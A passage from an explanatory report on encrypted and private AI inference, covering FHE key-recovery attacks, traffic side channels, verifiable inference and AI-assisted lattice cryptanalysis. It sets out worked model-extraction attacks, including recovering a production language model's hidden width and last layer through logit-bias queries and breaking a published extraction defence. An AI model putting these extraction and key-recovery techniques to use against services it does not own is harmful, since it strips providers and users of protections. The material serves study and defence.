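The amount of noise must be based on the largest error the computation could produce, whatever the actual error is. Estimating the error in each ciphertext and adding just enough noise to hide it would be more efficient, but Li and colleagues showed that this is insecure.

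The more results the key-holder shares, the more noise each one needs. In one kind of analysis, the noise grows in proportion to the number of results. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives a formally verified proof that it only needs to grow with the square root of that number. For 10,000 results, the noise then has to be 100 times what a single result needs, instead of 10,000 times, which saves between six and seven bits of precision.

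PALISADE's developers released a version with added noise before the attack became public, and they shared the method with other libraries. The added noise defeats the original attacks. But *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) cites several papers from 2024 that got around this fix when the key-holder had chosen the parameters for one computation and the operator performed another. OpenFHE, a current library, has a stricter mode that is still experimental. It requires a trial run to estimate the error, then a fresh key pair for the real run. The paper uses the default mode for its demonstrations and claims no protection against this kind of attack.

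Some research systems add far less noise than the proofs demand. In *HE-OFT* (2026), several parties fine-tune a model together and must cooperate to decrypt anything. They add noise eight times as large as that in a fresh ciphertext (three bits more), a value taken from a software library's tests. The paper estimates that with ten parties in each decryption, someone could recover the key after about 500,000 repeated queries.

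### Exact schemes can leak too

Cryptographers long thought that exact schemes such as BFV, BGV and TFHE were safe from this problem, and OpenFHE described them as safe in its account of the repair. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), that belief lasted until very recently. The belief depended on exact schemes always decrypting correctly, which they do only while the noise stays below its limit.

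The toy scheme can serve as an exact one if the key-holder rounds each result. It allows 16 different messages, so 16 wraps to 0. Suppose an attacker chooses the message 3, receives the encryption (57, 931) and multiplies both parts by 64. The message becomes 192, which wraps to 0. The error becomes −2 × 64 = −128, far beyond the limit of 32 in size, so the key-holder decrypts the result as 14 instead of 0. In arithmetic that wraps at 16, 14 is the same as −2, the original error. The attacker can subtract this error from the first ciphertext and solve for the secret as before.

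A sensible key-holder would refuse to decrypt the result of a computation that so obviously exceeds the noise limit, but the published attacks are harder to spot. *HE-OFT* describes one that looks for ciphertexts whose error is exactly zero, because each gives an exact equation for the key. The attacker has to see whether rounding succeeded, so the attack doesn't apply to CKKS.

One defence is to choose parameters that make a wrong result extremely unlikely for any computation the scheme allows. Another is to add noise before rounding, as with CKKS. Both use up room in the ciphertext. According to recent work cited in *Pushing Forward*, the stricter definition often leads to impractically large parameters because it does not depend on what a particular application does.

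Sharing a chatbot's answer as ordinary text is closer to sharing a result from an exact scheme. The client has already turned the decrypted numbers into tokens, which removes the small errors that the attack on CKKS needs.

### Time, address and size

Encryption hides what a request contains, but Belfort notes that the server's operator can still see when it arrived, how large it was and which network address it came from. A burst of requests from a law firm's address late at night could reveal something even if nobody can read them.

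Ordinary chatbots leak more than this because most of them stream an answer a few tokens at a time, and TLS encryption hides the text in each packet but not the packet's size or arrival time. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses classifiers trained on these patterns in the encrypted traffic of 28 language models. For many of the models, the classifiers could reliably detect whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, such as money laundering. Someone watching the network, for example at an internet provider, could do this without breaking any encryption.

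Bel-0 also streams its answers token by token, but its traffic should reveal much less. By Belfort's figures, a 100-token answer adds about 0.9 megabytes, or about 9 kilobytes per token. The size of a CKKS ciphertext depends on the ring degree and the modulus, so a short word takes up as much space as a long one. Timing should be uninformative too, because the operator's program can't read the data and so can't take shortcuts for easy tokens. It performs the same operations whatever the prompt contains. These conclusions come from the design, and measurements of a real service might still show differences in size or timing.

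The length of the answer is harder to hide. When the client decrypts the final token and tells the server to stop, anyone watching can count the tokens and tell a one-word reply from a long explanation. The server could hide the length by always generating the maximum number of tokens, but after a 128-token prompt, Bel-0 has room for 385 more, so every answer would take nearly four minutes. Padding prompts to a fixed length hides their size in the same way.

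A relay run by another company can hide the user's address from the server. But if each user has their own keys, the server's operator has to use the right set of evaluation keys for each request, so it can tell which requests come from the same user, even if it doesn't know who that is.

### Proving that the right model ran

Belfort concedes that Bel-0 doesn't prove that the operator ran the right model, but says conventional cloud AI services don't either. The comparison is fair for ordinary services but not for enclaves, which provide attestation.

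Encryption stops an operator who substitutes a cheaper model from recognising test questions and saving the real model for those. But encrypted tokens cost thousands of times as much as ordinary ones, so the substitution also saves far more money.

Providers sometimes change models without disclosing it. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the answers of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models with answers from the weights that Meta had released. For 11 of the services, the answers followed a measurably different distribution. The test doesn't identify the cause, and a provider may have stored the weights at lower precision or used different software without intending to deceive anyone. Users of an encrypted service could run the same kind of test, since they can decrypt the answers.

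Verifiable FHE would give stronger evidence. The operator would return the encrypted answer with a proof that it applied the agreed program to the ciphertext it received. The proof would have to be zero-knowledge to keep the weights secret. The model's owner would first publish a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The proof would then show that the operator used those weights and carried out every step correctly.

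Such proofs are possible because checking a computation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose an operator multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a product with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random vector, say (1, 2). Multiplying the second matrix by this vector gives (17, 23), and multiplying the first matrix by that result gives (63, 143). Multiplying the reported product by (1, 2) also gives (63, 143), so the product passes. If the operator had reported 49 instead of 50, the reported product would have given (63, 141) and failed the check.

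For large matrices, this check takes a tiny fraction of the work of the full multiplication. A wrong product is very unlikely to pass if the random numbers come from a large range. Proof systems build on similar random checks and add cryptography so that the checker never sees the matrices. Functions such as softmax need other methods.

The operator does most of the computation that a proof requires. *zkLLM* (2024), by Sun, Li and Zhang, can prove one complete pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. A GPU normally completes such a pass in seconds at most. One proof can cover many tokens, because a model can process a whole finished answer in a single pass.

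That system works on unencrypted data. Under FHE, the operator performs thousands of times as much arithmetic, and all of it would need proof. Much of this arithmetic is also awkward to prove, because proof systems typically handle exact equations under one modulus, while CKKS uses dozens of moduli and rounds numbers in every rescaling and key switch. For a model of Bel-0's size, a proof would therefore probably take far longer than the encrypted inference.

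A simpler check is to send the same ciphertext to two operators and compare their results. FHE uses whole-number arithmetic, so two honest operators that run exactly the same program with the same keys should return identical ciphertexts. This doubles the price and fails if the operators collude.

A wrong computation can also damage confidentiality. Suppose a malicious operator adds a step that turns the answer into nonsense whenever the prompt mentions cancer. The operator can't see whether this has happened, but if the user sends the prompt again, the operator has evidence that it mentions cancer. Li and Micciancio note more generally that no homomorphic scheme can withstand an attacker who submits ciphertexts of their own design and sees how they decrypt. Security claims for encrypted models usually assume a semi-honest operator, partly because such an operator wouldn't try this.

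### What AI-assisted cryptanalysis has done to the lattice assumptions

All of these schemes also depend on lattice problems staying hard to solve. Faisal reports that Bel-0 uses CKKS at a security level of 128 bits. Such figures account only for known attacks, and in 2026 AI models began to find new attacks.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's researchers, using Claude Mythos Preview, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. A result published on 30 November is more relevant to homomorphic encryption. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of ring-LWE, much faster than expected when the problems are very large.

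For a fixed rank (the number of polynomial components), the algorithm's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the ring degree. Cryptographers had expected exponential growth, like 2ⁿ. When n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, 2ⁿ grows by a factor of 2¹⁰²⁴, while n^(log n) grows by a factor of only 2²¹, from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²¹. These formulas leave out constant factors, which can be huge.

The attack's constants are so large that it is useless in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, considered the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two lattice-based NIST standards. Breaking them this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation and are already infeasible. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography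 results*, Ryan (2026) likewise tells companies that use the standards to do nothing for now.

Aaronson (2026) was more pessimistic before the paper was out, writing in *Now It Can Be Told* that ring-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he saw no imminent danger. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later update in which Aaronson points out that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The effect on real encryption may therefore depend strongly on whether someone can improve the running time's dependence on the rank.

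Homomorphic encryption is in some respects more exposed to the attack than the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards are. The attack applies to the kind of ring that CKKS normally uses, and its advantage over older attacks grows with the ring degree. CIRG explains that ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and add components for more security. CKKS designs instead raise the degree, often to 65,536. Ryan describes the attack as relevant only at extremely large degrees, and it isn't clear whether 65,536 is large enough. Ryan also says that the sizes of the modulus and the errors matter a great deal, and CKKS uses a much larger modulus than the standards do. CIRG estimated the attack's cost only for the standards, so its effect on encrypted AI remains unclear.

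Anthropic found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time on structured lattices. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. So far, the results for these attacks, like those for the quantum algorithm, describe only how running time grows with problem size.

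Plain LWE, which has no ring structure, now looks stronger. Anthropic found no improved attack on it, and CIRG says that some of the other results strengthen its theoretical foundation. Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on such problems and accept larger keys. Encrypted language models would then need much more memory and computation, because their evaluation keys are already very large and CKKS relies on the ring structure for packing.

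Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't published the details. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are built on lattices, like homomorphic encryption, so there is no reason here to think that the weaknesses threaten homomorphic encryption, though the companies didn't mention it in the statement.

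An operator can store ciphertexts and evaluation keys indefinitely and try to break the encryption again when better attacks or quantum computers arrive. A fraud score for a card payment will be useless by then, but a patient's history may still be sensitive decades later.

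## Recovering hidden weights from a model's answers, from 2016

Even if every lattice problem stays hard, encryption can't stop users from learning about a model's weights by asking it questions. The security definitions for encrypted inference require hiding everything except the output, which the user must be able to read and which depends on the weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) quote the Delphi designers' concession that their protocol does not hide what a prediction reveals. They add that researchers working on such protocols often assume this leak is small.

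Enclaves and obfuscated programs also return readable answers, so they have the same leak. Model extraction exploits this leak without needing a flaw in the encryption. Unlike the malicious client in Muse, the attacker doesn't have to break the protocol's rules.

### Solving for a simple model

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked cloud services that trained models for customers and then answered queries. Most of these services returned a confidence score with each prediction.

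Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no questions, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. It then turns the total t into a confidence p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Anyone who sees p can recover t, since t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a model with one input returns a confidence of 0.731 when the input is 0. The total is then 1, which must be the constant. If the confidence is 0.953 when the input is 1, the total is about 3, so the weight is about 2. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough.

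The team trained models in their own accounts and then attacked them through the public interface. Copying two logistic regressions on Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the longer attack lasted two and a half minutes. Copying two decision trees on another service, BigML, took up to 4,013 queries each. All four copies matched the originals on every tested input. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per 1,000 predictions, 4,013 queries would have cost about two dollars.

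A service can withhold the confidence scores and return only the label. Tramèr and colleagues still copied several kinds of model closely enough to match the original's labels on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as they did with the scores.

Thieves may copy a model to evade it as well as to get free predictions. For example, a fraudster with a copy of a fraud detector can privately search for payments that the detector will accept.

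### Finding where ReLU units switch

A neural network's weights are harder to recover because each ReLU may be on or off. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov exploited this by looking for the inputs at which a ReLU switches.

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3x − 6) and the next layer multiplies the result by 2. The attacker sees the output stay flat until x reaches 2, then rise with a slope of 6. If the unit instead has two inputs and computes ReLU(3x + 4y − 12), with the same multiplier, the slope changes by 6 in the x direction and by 8 in the y direction, so the unit's weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 3 and 4 with a multiplier of 2 or 6 and 8 with a multiplier of 1, but both networks give the same answers.

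The attacker can't tell from the bend which side the unit is active on. The slope of 2 × ReLU(3x − 6) goes from 0 to 6 at x = 2, while that of 2 × ReLU(6 − 3x) goes from −6 to 0. Both rise by 6, and the other units hide the starting slope. The attacker therefore has to find one more bit for each unit, called its sign. After that, the attacker can compute the first layer's outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

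This attack copied a network with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using roughly three million queries. The copy's output was always within about 0.00000003 of the original's. But in deeper networks the attack generally had to try every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues found the signs without this search. They nudged the input in a direction that changed one unit's sum a lot and the other units' sums only a little. The change reaches the output if the unit is on, but ReLU blocks it if the unit is off. Repeating this from 200 starting points gave a reliable answer for most units. On a network with eight hidden layers, finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

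That experiment recovered only the signs. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) points out that the experiment assumed the weight ratios were already known, and that the 2020 method for finding them fails in deeper layers.

### Attacks that see only the label

All these attacks on neural networks need precise numerical outputs. If a service returns only "dog" or "car", the attacker can't measure a slope, but can still find the boundary where the label changes. Suppose a network answers "dog" whenever y is greater than ReLU(x). The boundary is flat for negative x and slopes upwards for positive x, with a bend at x = 0, where the ReLU unit switches on.

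Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, traced the boundaries between a model's labels from one bend to the next. They reported extracting a network with 935,370 weights that classifies small colour photographs. The best earlier label-only attack had recovered four hidden units.

Later papers show that this demonstration relied on inside access to the network. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, note that it also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same unit, which they estimate at about 94 years for the first layer alone. Their own method took 6.4 hours, but they too used inside access to find the bends in this network.

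In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) completed the first label-only attack on trained deep networks. The networks were tiny, but the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Exact outputs | 100,480 weights, one hidden layer | All weights |
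| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Exact outputs | 4,020 weights, two hidden layers | All weights |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Exact outputs | 1.2 million weights, eight hidden layers | Signs only |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | Labels, with inside access for some steps | 935,370 weights, four hidden layers | All weights |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels | Four hidden layers of 64 units | Ratios for two layers and part of a third |
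| Ito and colleagues | Labels | Four or six hidden layers of 16 units | All units except those that are almost never on |

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's layout. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, removed this assumption for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. Their attack works out the layout from the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights, and it succeeded on every network they tested.

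### The last layer of a production language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered weights from the last layer of commercial language models. This layer multiplies a hidden state by a matrix to produce one score per token. The hidden state may have a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently.

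Consider a model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its last layer has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts lead to these hidden states and scores:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| Third | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, because every hidden state is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). An attacker who sees only the scores can find the hidden width, 2, by counting the lists that aren't combinations of earlier ones.

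The same lists reveal the last layer, up to a linear map. The first two lists, written side by side as columns, form a matrix with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This matrix is the secret matrix multiplied by a second matrix, whose columns are the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker doesn't know the second matrix and can't work it out from the scores, because the scores would stay the same if the owner multiplied the last layer by any invertible matrix and every hidden state by its inverse.

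Computers round their results, so real lists never combine exactly. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, measures how much each additional independent direction contributes, and the contributions drop sharply at the hidden width. On the open model LLaMA 65B, the attack found the correct width of 8,192. On GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, it found 757 because the model uses only 757 of them.

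### How the attack obtained the scores

Commercial services didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's score. An attacker could use these two features together to work out the full list.

The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token that was originally most likely. Suppose the bias is 20, and one of the four now has a log-probability of −1 while the originally most likely token has −4. The biased token is 3 ahead, so without the bias it would be 17 behind. Each query gives four such differences, and the attacker repeats this for other tokens and prompts. Without log-probabilities, the attacker can still adjust the bias until a token just becomes the most likely, though this takes more queries.

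OpenAI gave the team permission to attack five models and confirmed that all five widths were correct:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

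The team extracted the last layers of only ada and babbage and then deleted the data. To protect the other models, they only estimated the cost of extracting theirs.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak. On gpt-3.5-turbo they saw a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are often powers of two and faulty outputs can only increase the apparent width.

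They regard the leak as partly useful. Scores from different models almost never lie in the same space, so a customer who has mapped one model's space can notice when the provider substitutes another model. If the scores change but the space doesn't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

An encrypted service that leaves the choice of token to the user's computer would make the attack much easier, because it has to send the user a list of every token's score at each step of the answer. Carlini and colleagues considered such complete access unrealistic and used it as a starting point for explaining their attack. For a private model of width 4,096, the attack needs slightly more than 4,096 lists, or about 14 answers of 300 tokens, provided CKKS's errors are small enough. Choosing the token under encryption, as Bel-0 does, prevents this.

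### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google modified their interfaces after Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) says that major providers have since removed or restricted logit bias, which disables the original attacks.

The restrictions have not blocked every method. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, and explains how to calculate other tokens' probabilities from these. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models and Google's Gemini expose values for the top 20 tokens. The *Black-Box Inference* paper presents a method that needs less access than earlier ones and recovers a model's depth and number of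 weights as well as its width.

Rounding can also leak information. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so exact arithmetic would hide that amount. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use this rounding to recover the exact scores of two tokens in at most 52 queries. Their attack requires logit bias, but the only output it uses is the token the model picks. In a separate test, they extracted a small model's output layer from token choices alone, again up to a linear map.

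### Why full extraction has not followed

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In Llama-3-8B, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it has about 524 million of the eight billion. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the calculation there is not linear.

The attacks on ReLU networks don't transfer easily to language models either. They change the input by tiny amounts, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Its activation functions are usually smooth, so they lack the sharp bends these attacks look for. Attention and normalisation complicate the equations, and services return numbers with limited precision. Language models are also much larger. Llama-3-8B has more than 8,000 times as many weights as the photograph classifier in the 2024 label-only attack.

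Researchers have started to remove some of these obstacles. In *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), Abad, Carlet and colleagues studied ReLU networks that compute with 16-bit numbers, whereas earlier attacks generally assumed 64-bit numbers. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting. In November 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* reported an attack on a complete transformer layer, including multi-head attention, normalisation and the feed-forward block. The attack recovers weights that behave like the originals, using only the output for the last token.

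Llama-3-8B has 32 such layers in a row, and an attacker who queries the whole model sees only their combined effect. The attack on a single layer also uses inputs without the position information that language models normally add. The result refutes the argument that attention alone protects the weights, but it is still far from an attack on a commercial service.

Many providers store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, which might help an attacker. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues point out that only one version of the last layer would then consist of properly rounded values, so an attacker might be able to identify the original despite the unknown linear map. Finding that version means solving a whole-number problem similar to those behind some public-key encryption. This is hard in general, though perhaps not for every model.

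### Distillation copies behaviour

A competitor may not need a model's weights. In distillation, a developer collects the model's answers and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student starts with its own weights and can have a different size and layout. For example, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, used a model with 397 billion weights to train students with seven or eight billion.

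Two models can give the same answers with different weights. The simplest case is two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, found that a reconstructed network's predictions could agree closely with the original's even when the attack got more of the signs wrong.

Distillation therefore works with ordinary text and avoids the obstacles to recovering weights. But the student learns only from the answers collected. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including any that the distiller never thought to ask about.

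Someone distilling a model can focus on a few valuable skills. Diao and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic described large distillation campaigns that targeted reasoning, tool use and coding and were spread over many accounts. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute, but the strategy is plausible because many moderately active accounts look less suspicious than one very busy account.

### Defences against extraction and how they failed

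Many proposed defences make a model's answers less informative. Rounding, for instance, hides the tiny changes that attacks on ReLU networks measure. If a slope is 6 and the service rounds to two decimal places, moving the input by 0.0001 usually leaves the rounded output unchanged. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets around this by taking larger steps. A step of 1 changes the output by 6.00, which reveals the slope as long as no unit switches on or off during the step.

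Train to Defend, which Kurian and Aysu presented in 2025, changes the training instead. It penalises differences between the weights of selected pairs of units, so that both units in a pair should switch at nearly the same input, making their bends harder to tell apart. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues showed that the bends were still separate. For example, units that compute ReLU(3x − 6) and ReLU(3x − 6.3) have the same weight but switch at x = 2 and x = 2.1, so a probe much smaller than 0.1 can examine each bend separately. The old attack had failed later, when it grouped measurements by unit. It assigned two measurements to the same unit if enough of their weight ratios matched, so it merged similar units.

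The new rule compares all the available weights and the constant together. On six protected networks, it raised recovery of the first layer from 0% to 100%, with a relative error of at most about one in five million. The experiment shows that the defence fails, but the networks had no more than 64 units per layer, so the result does not make large models easier to extract.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues suggest several ways to protect a language model's last layer. A provider could replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, or forbid users from combining bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It could also add fake dimensions filled with random noise. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024, but it doesn't hide the real weights.

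Distillation is harder to prevent because the answers that users need are also the training data. Some methods change the wording of answers to make them poor training data, but this can also make them worse for honest users. Watermarks can show afterwards that someone trained on a model's answers, but they don't prevent it.

Diao and colleagues propose a defence that leaves each user's answers statistically unchanged. Their system sets the model's random numbers for picking tokens based on the query's meaning and how many similar queries the account has already made. If a distiller uses 50 accounts to ask 100 similar questions each, all the first queries share the same random numbers, all the second queries share another set, and so on. In the extreme case, the distiller gets 100 different answers instead of 5,000. Student models trained on such answers did worse in tests of mathematics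 and programming. A distiller can still collect more varied answers by sending more queries from each account, but this takes longer or attracts attention.

### Screening queries that the operator can't read

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists query monitoring among the protections available to cloud services. Extraction often produces unusual traffic. For example, the attack on production models repeats the same prompt many times with different biases, and attacks on ReLU networks send long series of almost identical inputs.

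Fully homomorphic encryption hides all of this from the operator, and other kinds of misuse monitoring have the same problem. Diao and colleagues' defence also depends on what a query means, so the operator would have to choose the random numbers under encryption too.

The operator can still restrict the output, because it decides which program to run on the ciphertext. It can leave out logit bias, round the result or return only the chosen token. It can also count requests, charge for them and check who opens an account, though someone distilling the model through many accounts can evade such limits.

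For now, the slowness of encrypted inference helps protect the model from distillation. At Bel-0's speed, one machine with eight GPUs would need more than five years to generate a million answers of 300 tokens each. Faster inference would make the service more useful to honest customers, but it would also shorten the time a distiller needs.

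## Encrypting the model itself, from 2001

In the encrypted inference described so far, the operator can't read the prompt but usually has the weights in plaintext. A model's owner may instead want to hide the weights from the operator. For example, a developer might let a hospital run a model on the hospital's own computers, so that no patient record leaves the building, but not want the hospital to have the weights. An enclave can hide them until somebody breaks into the chip. Cryptographic obfuscation would turn the model into a program that the hospital could run without being able to read its internals. Encrypting the weights under FHE also hides them, but then the model's answers are encrypted too.

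### A program that reveals only its answers

In 2001, seven cryptographers asked whether perfect obfuscation is possible. The full version of their paper, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), sets three conditions for an obfuscator O. The obfuscated program O(P) must compute the same function as the original program P. It can be only moderately larger and slower than P. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that having its code is no more useful than being able to submit inputs and read the outputs.

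More formally, for every efficient attacker A who has the code, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only query P, such that the difference

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]|

is negligible. Here A and S each output a single bit, such as a guess about whether P has some property.

Such an obfuscator would also have solved the loan company's problem from 1978. The company could write a program that contains a secret key, decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result. An obfuscated version of that program would let anyone compute on encrypted data.

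### The 2001 counterexample

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet these conditions for every program. Their counterexample starts with two programs, C and D, that both contain the same two random 128-bit strings, α and β. C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros for any other input. D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only query C and D learns almost nothing. To get anything but zeros, they would have to guess α or give D a program that turns α into β, and each attempt has about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of succeeding. They can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros.

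Someone who has the code, however well the obfuscator has scrambled it, can immediately tell the real C from the dummy by giving the code to D as input. D outputs 1 for the real C and, almost certainly, 0 for the dummy.

The researchers combine C and D into a single program, with an added input bit that selects between them. An attacker can fix that bit to split the obfuscated program into its two halves, then run one half with the other as its input.

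Digital circuits need an extra step because they have a fixed input length, and the obfuscated C may be too long for D to accept. The researchers therefore let D hand out an encrypted copy of α and perform single operations on encrypted bits. The attacker uses D to run C's code on the encrypted α, one operation at a time, and D then checks whether the result is β. With fully homomorphic encryption, the attacker could run C's code on the encrypted α without D's help.

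In the strongest version of the theorem, the attacker recovers the program's entire source code, even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time. Under widely believed assumptions, the theorem also covers simple circuits with a small, fixed number of layers, whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. A single unit of a neural network can act as such a gate, so an obfuscator limited to neural networks would face the same obstacle.

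The theorem doesn't show that any particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and left open whether obfuscation could work for some useful class of programs. Obfuscation is trivial for any program that an attacker can reconstruct exactly from queries, because the reconstruction reveals nothing that the queries didn't. They also proposed weaker definitions of obfuscation that their proof doesn't rule out, and one of these became the main goal of later research.

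### Indistinguishability obfuscation

That weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For instance, one circuit might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. In the earlier example of model extraction, two networks with different weights gave the same answers. An iO scheme would hide which one the owner used.

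This definition doesn't guarantee that any particular fact about the weights stays hidden, but iO hides at least as much as any other way of rewriting the model at the same size. Suppose a rewritten version, P′, gives the same answers as the original and hides a certain secret. Anyone with P′ could obfuscate it without knowing the secret, so the obfuscated P′ can't reveal the secret. The obfuscated original looks just like the obfuscated P′, so it can't reveal the secret either.

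For years, every proposed iO scheme relied on new assumptions that its designers had made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke many of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction based only on problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. It needs all four of these to be hard:

| Assumption | What an attacker must be unable to do |
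|---|---|
| Learning with errors | Tell equations with small errors from random numbers |
| Learning parity with noise | The same, when most equations are exact and a few are completely random |
| A simple random generator | Tell its output from random bits, although each bit depends on only a few bits of a shorter secret seed |
| SXDH | Tell gˣʸ from a random element after seeing gˣ and gʸ, in groups that have a pairing |

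A pairing is an operation, usually on elliptic curves, that lets someone multiply two hidden numbers once. Earlier work had reduced iO to one missing part, a generator that never multiplies more than two secret numbers together. Known generators of the simple kind in the table need to multiply more than two.

Jain and colleagues hide the generator's seed in equations of the second type. Errors in these equations are rare, so the researchers can calculate most of the output as if there were none and then correct the few places that come out wrong. They avoid long products by calculating parts of them in advance. For example, x³ takes only one multiplication if x² is already stored beside x.

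The pairing assumption now looks like the weakest of the four. Torpey (2026) reports in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'* that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave this warning on 6 December about BLS12-381, a widely used curve with a pairing. He was relying on rumours about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found, not on a published attack. If the rumours are right, the construction might need larger groups or a replacement for pairings.

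### How long an obfuscated program would take to run

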